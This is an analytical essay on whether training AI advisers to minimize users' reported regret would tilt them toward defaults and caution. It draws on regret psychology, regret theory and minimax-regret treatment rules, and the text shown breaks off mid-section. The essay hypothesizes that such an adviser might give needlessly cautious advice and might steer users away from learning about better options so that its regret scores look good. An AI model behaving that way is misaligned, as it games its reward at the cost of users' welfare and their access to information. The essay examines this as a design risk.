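# Regret minimization as a design objective and its tilt toward defaults and caution

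## What regret is and what it could mean to minimize it

Regret minimization means choosing so that you end up with as little regret as possible. Decision theorists proposed it in the 1950s as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, economists built theories of choice around regret in the 1980s, and computer scientists score learning algorithms by a quantity they also call regret. Regret minimization could also be a design objective for an AI system that gives advice. The developer would reward the system when its users had little to regret afterwards.

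Suppose an accountant asks an AI system whether to leave a secure job for a start-up that may not survive its second year. The system answers, she decides, and a year later the developer asks how much she regrets her decision. The developer turns her answer into a score and trains the system on many thousands of such scores, so that it less often gives advice that tends to precede regret. The result is a regret-trained adviser, an AI system whose training rewards it for lower reported regret among its users.

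Many people already bring such questions to AI systems. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) covers a sample of 1 million conversations with its Claude models. In roughly 6% of them, users sought guidance on what to do in their own lives, and about a quarter of those conversations concerned work and careers. The company graded the answers for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, but could not tell from the transcripts whether the advice had changed anyone's mind. It suggested following up with users to find out.

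Scoring advice after the fact has a precedent in research. *RLHS* (2025) describes a method in which a real or simulated user acts on a chatbot's suggestion, for instance by buying an item, and an AI model simulates how the purchase turns out. An evaluator then rates the chatbot without having to guess the outcome. The evaluator rates overall satisfaction. Asking about regret instead would barely change the procedure, but it may greatly change what the chatbot learns.

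### Regret, disappointment and guilt

Felt regret is the painful thought that one would be better off had one chosen differently. Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007), in *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, give two conditions for it: the person contributed to the outcome, and another decision would have led to a better one. Regret comes with self-blame and a wish to undo the choice.

Disappointment needs neither condition. It arises when better luck would have brought a better outcome. *Emotional Reactions to the Outcomes of Decisions* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 1998) illustrates the difference with two actions whose payoffs depend on which of four equally likely states occurs. Across the four states, action A pays $100, $50, $25 and nothing, respectively, while action B pays nothing, $100, $50 and $25. Someone who picks B gets $25 in the fourth state. This is a poor result, but A would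 have paid nothing, so they have reason to feel disappointment but not regret. Someone who picks A gets twice as much in the second state, $50, but has reason for regret because B would have paid $100.

The same researchers asked 130 students to recall an event that they had either intensely regretted or found intensely disappointing, and to complete sentences beginning "If only". In the regret group, 44 of 65 students first changed something they had done, compared with 26 of 65 in the disappointment group. Both groups remembered feeling about equally bad, so the emotions differed in kind rather than strength. In a second experiment, 50 students all read the same story about a traveller who stays out late, forgets the alarm, gets a puncture and misses a tour bus. Students told to imagine different behaviour expected more regret than disappointment, and students told to imagine different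 circumstances expected the reverse. How much regret the accountant reports will therefore depend partly on what she is thinking about when asked.

Guilt is closer to regret. In *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt* (Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2008), participants imagined leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor at night, and then either they or their mother tripping over the shoes and breaking a foot. On a scale from 0 to 10, average guilt was 5.3 when the participants were the ones hurt and 7.8 when their mother was. Regret rose only from 6.3 to 7.2, which was not statistically significant, though an experiment with 50 participants could easily have missed a modest effect.

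*Guilt and regret* (Berndsen, van der Pligt and colleagues, 2004) drew a sharper line: guilt follows harm to others, and regret follows harm to oneself. People's memories do not fit this distinction well. When Zeelenberg and Breugelmans asked 48 students for an experience of regret, 30 described harm to somebody else. Regret looks like the broader emotion, so the accountant's answer may include what her choice did to her family. It may also include what she had hoped to become. *The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret from guilt* (Zhang, Zeelenberg and colleagues) reports two studies with 1,998 Chinese and American participants, which found more regret over falling short of one's ideal self than over falling short of the self one ought to be. An accountant who had always wanted to build something could therefore have plenty to regret if she stays put.

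### Four quantities with one name

An instruction to minimize regret is incomplete until someone specifies which kind of regret. Felt regret is one candidate, but it is private and comes and goes over years. People can also regret a choice that turned out well. Zeelenberg and Pieters borrow the example of a man who drives home from a party slightly drunk, arrives safely, and regrets it the next morning when he thinks about what might have happened. An adviser that minimized felt regret would have to consider how its users decide as well as how their choices turn out.

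Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel about a choice she is still making. Economists have modelled how it affects what people choose. It is a flawed training target because an adviser can lower it before anything has happened, either by steering the person to the option she dreads less or by assuring her that she will be fine. People also tend to expect more regret than they later feel.

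Developers can collect only reported regret, meaning what people say or show about their regret when someone asks or observes them. For example, in *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them on 1,445 social media sessions to predict regret before a session begins, so that an app could step in. The gap between how long people had meant to spend and how long they thought they had spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as the length of the session. This supports measuring reported regret, because a count of minutes would have missed that gap.

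How and when people are asked about regret also matters. In *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?*, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked a single question per session instead of using the standard five-item Decision Regret Scale, to avoid tiring participants. They cautioned that people may need time to reflect before they know how much they regret something, which would make immediate answers less reliable.

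Inferring regret from behaviour avoids the need for a survey but introduces other errors. *On bad decisions and disconfirmed expectancies* (Zeelenberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2000) reviews research on dissatisfied customers. Disappointed customers complained to the provider and told other people, while regretful customers switched providers and tended to say less about it. A developer who measured regret by counting complaints would therefore mostly be counting disappointment.

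Formal regret is the value of the best available option minus the value of the option chosen, whether or not anyone feels regret. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) simulated a recommender that suggests a leisure trip only when the expected formal regret is below a set tolerance, and otherwise leaves the traveller to choose alone. The travellers were also simulated, so the study doesn't measure felt regret. Average net benefit per trip was 0.242, compared with 0.089 with an ordinary recommender and 0.052 with none. A loose tolerance worked best, since stricter ones blocked suggestions too often and reduced the gains.

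Formal regret is not intuitive for people either. For one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), a paper on training AI from human preferences, the researchers had to teach participants to compute regret piece by piece before asking them to judge by it.

The accountant's choice shows how much these objectives can differ. Suppose the start-up has a 60% chance of success, and we score her possible lives in points. Suppose she reports exactly her formal regret when she knows what the other option would have brought, and no regret when she doesn't. If she leaves and the start-up fails, she knows what her old job was worth. If she stays, she never learns how the start-up did.

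| | Start-up succeeds (60%) | Start-up fails (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value if she leaves | 100 | 10 | 64 |
| Value if she stays | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Formal regret if she leaves | 0 | 40 | 16 |
| Formal regret if she stays | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Reported regret if she leaves | 0 | 40 | 16 |
| Reported regret if she stays | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adviser that minimizes formal regret tells her to leave. An adviser that minimizes reported regret tells her to stay, which leaves her 14 points worse off on average, even though the adviser's scores look perfect. The two advisers disagree only because the example assumes that she won't learn the start-up's fate if she stays. They would agree if she learned it either way, and a start-up that succeeds may well turn up in the news.

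### What caution can mean

For the accountant, staying in the secure job is cautious in at least four senses. It is the default, meaning what happens if she does nothing. It requires no action. It is the conventional option if most people in her position would also stay. It is also the low-variance option, meaning its possible outcomes lie close together. Because all four senses apply to the same option, the differences between them are hard to see in her case.

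Buying a home with a large mortgage shows how a preference for convention can conflict with preferences for the default, inaction and low variance. A couple might have a lease that renews itself every year, while most people of their age and income own their homes. They could put their savings of $40,000 into a $400,000 house and borrow the rest. Buying would be conventional, but it would also be an action, a departure from the default and a risk. Leaving aside interest and fees, a 10% fall in the price would wipe out their savings and a 10% rise would double them. An adviser who favored convention would tell them to buy, while one who favored any of the other three would tell them to keep renting.

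Default and inaction are harder to separate, since doing nothing always produces the default, but a person can also reach the default by acting. The accountant could let the offer lapse, or she could weigh it for a month and write a letter turning it down. Both keep her where she is, but writing the letter is an action, and she may look back on it differently.

Regret favours some of the four kinds of caution more than others. Zeelenberg and Pieters report that anticipated regret pushed consumers toward brand names over generics in one line of research, and toward the status quo in another. But regret aversion, the willingness to give up some expected value to avoid regret, can make people choose the riskier option when they expect to find out how it would have done. A regret-trained adviser might well lean toward convention without leaning toward safety, so each tendency needs its own evidence.

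### The argument in four premises

The argument against training an adviser to minimize regret is that the adviser would learn to recommend default, conventional and safe options even to users who would be better off with something else. This argument depends on four premises, each of which could be false independently of the others.

1. The adviser earns its reward for low reported regret. This fails if developers train on something else, such as expert judgements of the advice, or give regret reports too little weight to matter.

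2. At equal loss, people report more regret after acting than after not acting, after departing from convention than after following it, and when they can see that an alternative would have been better. This fails if the differences vanish or reverse by the time the developer asks.

3. Training exploits these differences, so that the adviser lowers reported regret partly by changing which kind of option it recommends and not only by recommending better ones. This fails if the differences are too faint to learn from amid the noise in people's answers, or if the developer corrects for them first.

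4. The advice that results is worse for users than advice aimed at their welfare, meaning how well their lives go for them as distinct from how they rate a decision. This fails if, for example, people left to themselves take too many chances, so that a push toward caution does them good.

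## Regret theory and the effect of anticipated regret on choice

People who expect to regret a choice may make a different one. David Bell and, independently, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden built regret theory on this idea in 1982. They offered it as an alternative to expected utility theory, the standard account, in which a person gives each outcome a value (its utility), multiplies that value by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest total. In the standard account, $50 is worth the same to someone whatever they turned down to get it, but in regret theory it is worth less if the rejected option would have paid $100 and more if it would have paid nothing.

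In regret theory, anticipated regret sometimes leads people to play safe, but it can also lead them to gamble. When they choose how much of something to take, it tends to lead them to a middle amount. So if an adviser trained to minimize regret is cautious in all its advice, anticipated regret of this kind can't fully explain that caution.

### The choice rule

Regret theory compares two options one state of the world at a time, a state being one way that events outside the person's control could turn out. Write c(A) for the plain utility of what option A delivers in a given state, meaning the utility it would have if it had simply fallen into the person's lap. Someone who picks A over B gets c(A) plus an adjustment, R, which depends on the gap between c(A) and c(B). The adjustment is negative when A turns out worse than B (regret) and positive when A turns out better (Loomes and Sugden called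 this rejoicing). Someone who picks B gets c(B) plus the adjustment for the opposite gap. Subtract the second total from the first, and the result is the net advantage of having picked A in that state:

Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d), where d = c(A) − c(B)

The person multiplies Q(c(A) − c(B)) by the probability of each state, adds up the results, and chooses A if the sum is positive.

Q is skew-symmetric by construction, meaning that Q(−d) = −Q(d). A state in which A is 10 ahead counts for A as much as an equally likely state in which it is 10 behind counts against it. If Q is also linear, a gap twice as large counts twice as much, and the rule picks the same options as expected utility theory. A person could therefore feel strong regret and still choose as though she felt none, as long as her regret grew in proportion to what she had missed.

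The theory makes its distinctive predictions only when Q is convex for gains, meaning that a gap twice as large counts more than twice as much. Convexity makes people regret averse by giving large regrets disproportionate weight. Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue (2007), in *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory*, call it the crucial assumption in both the original theory and most of its applications to insurance and finance.

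### Long shots and likely gains

To see what convexity does, let utility equal money, and let Q be the square of the gap, with a minus sign in front when the gap is negative. Suppose someone is offered a sure $40 or a gamble, and will learn the gamble's outcome either way.

| Gamble offered against a sure $40 | Weight for the gamble | Weight for the sure $40 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% chance of $200 | 20% × 160² = 5,120 | 80% × 40² = 1,280 | Gamble |
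| 80% chance of $50 | 80% × 10² = 80 | 20% × 40² = 320 | Sure $40 |

Both gambles are worth $40 on average, so she would be indifferent in each case if she cared only about the average. Regret aversion pushes her toward the long shot in the first case and toward the certain payment in the second. If she takes the sure $40 over the long shot, she has a small chance of missing out on $160, and that large miss contributes most to her total expected regret. With the 80% gamble, the large miss comes from gambling, because she could end up with nothing instead of the sure $40. She is indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $0 or $100, because she could miss out on $50 either way.

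With this Q, she prefers a gamble that pays either one prize or nothing to a sure amount equal to its average payoff whenever the chance of winning is below one half. She will even accept a lower average to take the gamble. The long shot's prize could fall from $200 to $120, making the gamble worth only $24 on average, before she would accept the sure $40.

The same reasoning explains why people insure against losses. Someone who faces a 20% chance of losing $200 can pay $40 to remove the risk. If she pays and no loss occurs, she is $40 worse off than if she hadn't paid. If the loss occurs, she is $160 better off. Regret theory gives the larger difference disproportionate weight, so it predicts that she pays. Expected utility theory has trouble explaining why the same people buy both lottery tickets and insurance, and Bell used regret to explain it.

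The accountant weighing a start-up against her secure job can be pushed toward risk in the same way. Leaving is worth 100 points if the start-up succeeds and 10 if it fails, and staying is worth 50. If the chance of success drops to 40%, leaving is worth 46 points on average, so she should stay. But the weight for leaving is 40% × 50² = 1,000, and the weight for staying is 60% × 40² = 960. If she expects to hear how the start-up did, regret aversion leads her to leave anyway.

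Regret theory also accounts for a famous puzzle. In 1979, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Most people (82%) chose the sure payment. But when the choice was between a 34% chance of 2,400 and a 33% chance of 2,500, 83% chose the chance of 2,500. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options, so under expected utility theory, people who chose the sure payment should also choose the 34% chance of 2,400.

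Regret aversion gives people a reason to choose the safer option in the first problem and the larger prize in the second. In the first, the 1% chance of being 2,400 behind has a weight of 57,600, while the 33% chance of being 100 ahead has a weight of only 3,300. In the second, if separate draws settle the two gambles, either one can easily pay while the other doesn't. The weights are then close, at about 1.31 million for the 2,400 and 1.36 million for the 2,500, which favors the larger prize.

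### Preferences that run in a circle

If Q is convex, a person can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose someone draws a ball that is equally likely to be red, green or blue, and three options pay as follows.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $90 | $30 | $0 |
| B | $0 | $90 | $30 |
| C | $30 | $0 | $90 |

Each option offers the same three prizes at the same odds. Compared with B, A pays $90 more on red, $60 less on green and $30 less on blue. Squaring these differences gives 8,100 for A and 3,600 + 900 = 4,500 for B, so she picks A. The same calculation puts B above C and C above A.

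Most decision theorists require preferences to be transitive, which rules out such circles, and many regard regret theory's violation of this requirement as a decisive objection to it as a guide to rational choice. Their standard argument is the money pump. A woman who holds C would pay a little to swap it for B, pay again to swap B for A, and pay again to swap A for C. She would then be back where she started, having paid three times.

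Loomes and Sugden defended intransitive choice. They argued that if people really experience regret, having A after rejecting B is different from having A after rejecting C, and nobody is obliged to value the two equally. The cycle of preferences also disappears when the chooser sees all three options together, because none then compares better than the others. Sugden (1993), in *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, later derived a form of the theory from axioms much like those the statistician Leonard Savage had used for expected utility, but without transitivity. Their argument about regret seems right about the experience, but it helps less against a trader who reveals one swap at a time. An adviser could do the same damage unintentionally, since the pair of options it happens to compare last could settle what the user picks.

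### Testing the theory

Regret theory makes two predictions that most of its rivals don't. One is that preferences can run in circles. The other is that people's preference between two gambles can change when the prizes line up differently across the states, even though each gamble keeps its own prizes and odds. Economists call this a juxtaposition effect. For example, the theory predicts that people would be indifferent between A and B above if separate draws settled them, but would prefer A if one ball settled both.

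For years, most evidence against expected utility theory came from experiments that did not directly test the alternatives. *Testing for Regret and Disappointment in Choice under Uncertainty* (Loomes and Sugden, 1987) reported an early experiment designed to do so. *The Impact of Regret on the Demand for Insurance* (Braun and Muermann, 2004) describes its results as weak, but adds that Loomes found a strong influence of regret when he refined the experiment in 1988.

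In 1993, Chris Starmer and Sugden identified a confound. To change how prizes line up, an experimenter often has to split an event. A 30% chance of a prize might appear as one block in the first display and as separate blocks of 10% and 20% in the second. People give a prize more weight when they see it in two places, an error known as event-splitting, and this can produce the same pattern that regret theory predicts.

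Reviewers disagree about how much evidence survived. Braun and Muermann thought the effect of regret was only slightly weaker than it had seemed. Krähmer and Stone (2005), in *Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems*, report that juxtaposition effects largely disappeared once the design controlled for event-splitting. They also describe later work by Starmer and Sugden, in which the distinctive choices appeared when the display drew attention to what each option would have paid in the same state, and seemed to disappear when it did not. This dependence on the display is a problem for a general theory of choice, and it means that whoever lays out the options has some control over how much anticipated regret affects the choice.

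Bleichrodt and colleagues instead measured Q directly, using choices that event-splitting could not affect. They recruited 82 students in Rotterdam, paid each €10, and let one in ten play one of their choices for real.

In the first stage, each student repeatedly chose between two options. One paid €200 with a one-third chance and €100 otherwise, and the other paid a larger sum with a one-third chance and €40 otherwise. A computer adjusted the larger sum until the student was roughly indifferent, then replaced the €200 with that sum and repeated the procedure. Each increase made up for the same drop from €100 to €40, so the sums were equally spaced in utility. Starting from €200, the median sums were €390, €610, €810, €1,000 and €1,220.

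The second stage compared gaps of different sizes. For example, a student might choose between two options, one of which was two steps ahead in one event and one step behind in the other. The computer varied the probability of the first event until the student was indifferent. If Q were a straight line, the student would be indifferent at a probability of one third. The median answer was 40%, so a gap of two steps counted only about one and a half times as much as a gap of one.

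| Size of the gap, in steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 1 | 1.53 | 2.25 | 3.18 | 4.33 |
| Q if it were a straight line | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The second step adds only 0.53, about half as much as the first. From the third step on, each adds more than the one before, as convexity requires. The researchers classed 30 of the 56 students they analysed as convex, 12 as concave (curving the other way) and 14 as mixed. They had already excluded another 26, mostly for extreme risk aversion or for choosing options that were plainly worse. When they also excluded the 16 most risk-seeking students, the curvature of the median Q over the whole range was no longer statistically significant.

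A 20% chance of climbing five steps, against a sure climb of one, has the same structure as the 20% chance of $200 against a sure $40. Because of the slow start, the long shot now loses on the median figures, by 80% × 1 = 0.80 to 20% × 3.18 = 0.64. Convexity helps the long shot only when the gaps being compared are larger. For example, a one-in-three chance of being four steps ahead just outweighs a two-in-three chance of being two steps behind, by 1.06 to 1.02. Bleichrodt and colleagues can still construct a circle from the median figures, but in two of its three comparisons the winning side is ahead by less than 5%.

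Bleichrodt and colleagues offer two explanations for the slow start. Small sums may not provoke regret, or students may have started from a probability of 50% and adjusted too little, which would make Q look flatter than it is. A failed consistency check suggests that something besides regret affected the choices. The gap of two steps, which had counted for about 1.5 in the main measurement, counted for about 2.8 when one of the options guaranteed at least €610. Bleichrodt and colleagues suspect loss aversion, a cautious tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, which is not part of regret theory. Once €610 is safe, ending up with €200 would feel like losing money.

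Where Q was convex in this study, it made choices less risk averse. Bleichrodt and colleagues note that Richard Larrick and Terry Boles found something similar in a negotiation experiment and suggested that regret might improve decisions in organizations, which tend to be too timid.

Studies that ask people about their feelings also support a role for anticipated regret. Krähmer and Stone describe experiments by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which people chose between gambles and rated how they would feel about the possible results. The choices fitted a model in which people pick the option they expect to enjoy most, allowing for both regret and disappointment. The general idea that people anticipate regret and choose accordingly therefore has better support than the specific 1982 formula. Predicting which way regret will push someone requires knowing the size of the gaps between outcomes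 and how the options are presented, and even then the prediction is unreliable.

### Choices of degree

The accountant has two options, leaving or staying. Regret aversion has a more consistent effect on the many decisions that involve choosing an amount, such as how much to invest or how much insurance to buy.

Harry Markowitz shared the 1990 Nobel Prize in economics for working out the mathematics of diversification. In *What Harry Markowitz Meant*, the financial journalist Zweig recounts how Markowitz divided his own pension contributions in the 1950s. By his own theory, Markowitz should have calculated how the available investments had moved together in the past. Instead, he pictured his grief if the stock market soared without him, or if it crashed with all his money in it. He put half of his contributions into bonds and half into stocks. "My intention was to minimize my future regret,"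 he told Zweig. He later spread his money across asset classes in a more orthodox way.

Some arithmetic shows why he ended up in the middle. Suppose he has $100 to invest, and stocks will do either $20 better or $20 worse than bonds, with equal chances. If he puts everything in stocks or everything in bonds, he will have either no regret or $20 of it. If he puts half in each, he will have $10 of regret whatever happens. The average is $10 in every case, so if regret were proportional to the money missed, he would have no reason to split. If regret grows with the square of the money missed, the average is 200 at either extreme and 100 in the middle. An even split is never the best choice in hindsight, because all stocks or all bonds always does better, but it is never more than $10 short of the best.

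Regret aversion pulls investors who hold only bonds or only stocks toward a mix of the two. Consider a nervous investor who holds only bonds. She can only regret missing a rise in stocks. Moving the first $10 into stocks cuts her squared regret after a rise from 400 to 324, and adds only 4 after a fall. At even odds, the reduction far outweighs the increase, so regret aversion draws her toward more risk. For an investor who holds only stocks, the same calculation applies in reverse, and he moves $10 into bonds.

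An investor who minimizes squared regret would put more money in stocks as their odds improved, but she would still split her money. If stocks had a 70% chance of coming out ahead, she would put 70% of her money in them, and at a 30% chance she would put in 30%. An investor who cared only about the average return would hold nothing but stocks in the first case and none in the second. Someone who cares about both return and regret would end up somewhere in between.

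Braun and Muermann proved a similar result for insurance. When a person has more than two options, it is less obvious which rejected one she will look back on. They assume she compares her outcome with that of whichever option turned out best, so the difference in utility between the two is her formal regret. Her overall satisfaction is the utility of her wealth minus a penalty that grows more than proportionally with this regret.

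In standard theory, a risk-averse person insures fully when the premium is fair, meaning equal to the average payout, and buys no insurance once the premium is high enough. Braun and Muermann show that a regret-averse person buys partial cover in both cases.

A person faces a 10% chance of losing $1,000, and full cover costs a fair $100. If she insures fully, she has $100 of regret if no loss occurs, which is the likely outcome. With 90% cover she has $90 of regret whether or not the loss occurs, and her average squared regret falls from 9,000 to 8,100. Suppose instead that full cover costs $300, and that she would buy none at this price if she ignored regret. Without cover she would have $700 of regret if the loss occurred, and her average squared regret would be lowest with about 38% cover. Her ordinary preferences about money favor full cover at $100 and no cover at $300, so in each case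 she buys an amount between the one they favor and the one that minimizes her average squared regret. Regret makes no difference at some price between the fair one and the one that would make her go without, and that price is the same however regret averse she is.

Braun and Muermann suggest that this could explain why people pay so much for low deductibles, the part of a loss that the customer bears. Among more than 4.8 million American drivers insured in 1962, about 54% had chosen the lowest deductible on offer and 46% the next lowest. An analysis at the time found that almost none of them paid premiums that made sense under expected utility theory. Regret could explain buying extra cover at high prices, but so could a dislike of paying out of pocket. Braun and Muermann cite an experiment that compared two policies with the same average value, one with a deductible and the other with no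 deductible, a higher premium and a rebate for making no claim. More than two thirds of participants preferred the second policy, a preference that regret over the final sums of money hardly explains.

They also see a potential for abuse, because an insurer whose marketing made customers more regret averse might be able to raise both its prices and its sales. Where insurance is cheap, the same marketing could lead people to buy too little.

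Companies face a similar decision over exchange rates. A German exporter that expects a payment in dollars next year can hedge by fixing the payment's value in euros today. If it hedges everything, it misses a gain when the dollar rises, and if it hedges nothing, it takes a preventable loss when the dollar falls. *Applying regret theory to investment choices* (Michenaud and Solnik, 2008) models such a decision with two separate risks, the volatility of the outcome and the risk of regret. A full hedge removes the volatility but leaves the risk of regret. The model's results differ sharply from those of models based on expected utility, loss aversion or disappointment. *Foreign Exchange Rate Exposure of Companies under Dynamic Regret* extends the model to two periods, because companies see how one hedge turned out before they decide on the next.

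Krähmer and Stone model whether regret makes someone stick or switch when she makes two similar choices in a row. Repeating her first choice spares her from learning what the alternative would have brought. But switching lets her make up for a possible missed opportunity, since she will at least have some of the rejected option if it turns out well. In their model, she sticks when the second decision matters little and becomes more willing to switch as more depends on it. For example, an accountant who turned down one start-up might also decline a weekend project with another, then accept a full-time offer from a third.

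## Regret as a measure of lost value in decision rules and learning algorithms

In regret theory, people choose differently because missing out hurts. Statisticians and computer scientists use "regret" to mean only the value missed. No version of this formal regret is a feeling. A patient who is delighted with her treatment has formal regret if another treatment would have given her five more years of life. So does a program that picks advertisements, if a different advertisement would have earned more.

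Minimizing formal regret does not by itself favor caution. In medicine, it usually means adopting new treatments on weaker evidence than regulators ask for. In machine learning, it requires an algorithm to try options on which it has little data.

### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose someone has to choose between a status quo worth 50 and an innovation worth 40 if it fails and 90 if it works. She has no idea how likely it is to work.

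| | Innovation fails | Innovation works | Worst result | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 50 | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Adopt the innovation | 40 | 90 | 40 | 10 |

The maximin rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied in the 1940s, picks the option with the best worst case. Here that is the status quo, and it would still be if a successful innovation were worth 9,000, because only the worst result counts.

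In 1951, Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret instead, a rule that picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest possible regret is 40 for keeping the status quo and 10 for adopting the innovation, so minimax regret picks the innovation. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes the result as the choice that stays nearest to the best one across all the states the chooser thinks possible.

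*Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) shows that the maximin criterion typically leads to rules that ignore the data and keep the status quo. However good the data look, the innovation could still be worse, and the only sure way to avoid that loss is never to adopt it.

*Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) describes a planner who knows how well off people are under the current policy, on a scale from 0 to 1, and what share of them prefer a proposed replacement. Under maximin, she keeps the current policy no matter how many people prefer the new one. Under minimax regret, she switches if the share who prefer the new one is larger than the average score under the current policy. If that average is 0.6, she switches only if more than 60% prefer the new policy.

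An awkward property of minimax regret is that an option nobody picks can change the choice between the others. If a third option, worth 100 if the innovation fails and nothing if it works, is added to the table, the best possible result when the innovation fails becomes 100. The maximum regret is then 60 for the innovation, 50 for the status quo and 90 for the new option. Nobody takes the new option, but its presence has switched the choice from the innovation to the status quo. An adviser that followed this rule would give different advice depending on which options it had considered and rejected.

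Savage himself lost faith in the rule. In his preface to the second edition of *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. He thought people should assign their own probabilities to the possible states and work from those.

### Average regret and expected utility

Someone who has probabilities can minimize her average regret instead of her largest. This turns out to be the same as maximizing expected utility. Write u(c, s) for the utility of option c in state s, and u*(s) for the utility of the best option in that state. Then:

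Expected regret of c = E[u*(s) − u(c, s)] = E[u*(s)] − E[u(c, s)]

The term E[u*(s)] does not depend on the decision-maker's choice, so the option with the lowest expected regret also has the highest expected utility.

If the innovation in the table works with probability p, the expected regret is 10(1 − p) for adopting it and 40p for keeping the status quo. Adopting has the lower expected regret once p exceeds 20%, which is also when its average value, 40 + 50p, exceeds the status quo's 50. Likewise, leaving her job gives the accountant 14 points less expected regret than staying and 14 points more value on average.

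An adviser that minimized average formal regret would therefore give the same advice as one that maximized its users' average utility. Such an adviser would lean toward the default only if something in the calculation changed.

The weights could be unequal, since experiments suggest that people often mind regret more when it follows from acting. If we multiply regret after acting by w, the innovation's largest regret becomes 10w, and minimax regret keeps the status quo once w exceeds 4. Under average regret, the chance of success that justifies the innovation rises gradually, from 20% with equal weights to 33% when w is 2 and 50% when w is 4.

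People could also be unable to compare their choice with the alternatives. The proof needs u*(s) to be the same whatever the person chooses. That condition fails if only the regret that users report counts, because the best option the accountant knows about depends on what she did. An adviser trained on such reports could learn to prefer options that keep users from finding out about better ones.

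Finally, the penalty could be nonlinear, as it is in regret theory when Q is convex. With squared regret, for example, the calculation no longer splits into two separate terms.

### How much evidence a new treatment needs

In 2004, Manski applied minimax regret to a planner who must use the results of a randomized trial to choose between a standard treatment and an innovation for everyone else. Trial results vary by chance, so the planner chooses a rule for acting on them. As *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) explains, the regret of such a rule is the probability that it leads to the worse treatment, multiplied by the welfare patients then lose.

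Medicine relies on hypothesis tests instead. The planner adopts the new treatment only if results this good would be unlikely if it were no better than the standard one. *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2014) quotes international guidance that drug trials conventionally allow at most a 5% chance of wrongly adopting a treatment and a 10% to 20% chance of wrongly rejecting one. The US Food and Drug Administration normally wants a new drug to pass in two separate trials. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) objects that a clinician who cares about patients has no evident reason to accept a so much higher chance of wrongly rejecting a treatment than of wrongly adopting one.

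*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example of the losses the convention can cause. Patients live one year on average with the standard treatment, and either a third of a year or five years with the innovation.

| Chance of wrongly adopting / wrongly rejecting | Regret if the standard treatment is better | Regret if the innovation is better |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 20% (the usual test) | 5% × 2/3 = 1/30 of a year | 20% × 4 = 4/5 of a year |
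| 20% / 5% (reversed) | 20% × 2/3 = 2/15 of a year | 5% × 4 = 1/5 of a year |

Reversing the error rates cuts the largest regret from almost ten months to less than two and a half.

Tetenov (2012), in *Statistical treatment choice based on asymmetric minimax regret criteria*, calculated how heavily a planner would have to weigh the regret from adopting an inferior innovation, relative to the regret from rejecting a superior one, to justify conventional significance tests. He multiplied the first regret by a weight, K, and found the rule that minimizes the larger of the two worst cases. With equal weights and normally distributed errors, the planner picks whichever treatment did better in the trial, by however little. K has to be about 102 for a 5% test to be the best rule, and about 970 for a 1% test.

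K has to be this large because a strict test makes one regret much smaller than the other. Suppose we measure benefits in standard errors, the typical size of the trial's random error. If the planner adopts the innovation whenever its estimated benefit is above zero, her worst expected regret is about 0.17, both from adopting a bad innovation and from rejecting a good one. Under a 5% test, she adopts it only when the estimate is above 1.64. The first regret then falls to about 0.008 and the second rises to about 0.84, roughly 102 times as much.

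An ordinary dislike of losses would lead to far less caution than this. Tetenov (2014) notes in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information* that giving regret from mistaken adoption three times the weight of regret from a missed benefit would lead to a 34% test, under which the planner adopts the innovation once its estimated benefit passes about 0.4 standard errors. By the same arithmetic, an AI adviser whose users mind regret three times as much after acting as after not acting would be somewhat slow to recommend a change, but much less so than a drug regulator.

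Tetenov defends regulators on different grounds: a firm may profit from approval of a drug it knows is useless. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the firm will pay for the trial when its chance of passing is above 5%, so a 5% test is just strict enough to deter it. This is a good reason to be wary of options that somebody profits from promoting, but it doesn't support caution in general.

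Minimax regret can also be more cautious than a hypothesis test. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) compared the two on real data. The test was more conservative in most disagreements, but in 18 subgroups minimax regret withheld a treatment that a test at the 5% or 10% level would have provided. Many of these disagreements arose where one arm of the trial was larger than the other.

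The exact rule depends on the size of the trial arms as well as their success rates. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026) gives the version that Jörg Stoye derived in 2009 for treatments that either succeed or fail. For each treatment, the planner subtracts half the number of patients from the number of successes, then picks the treatment with the larger surplus. If 32 of 40 patients recover on the innovation and 43 of 60 on the standard treatment, the surpluses are 12 and 13. She keeps the standard treatment, although its success rate was 72% and the innovation's was 80%. The rule does not favor the status quo, because she would adopt the innovation despite its lower success rate if the two sets of results were swapped.

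*On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play* (2025) notes that researchers have derived exact minimax regret rules for very few problems, so policymakers often can't use minimax regret without an approximation.

### Giving the innovation to some people

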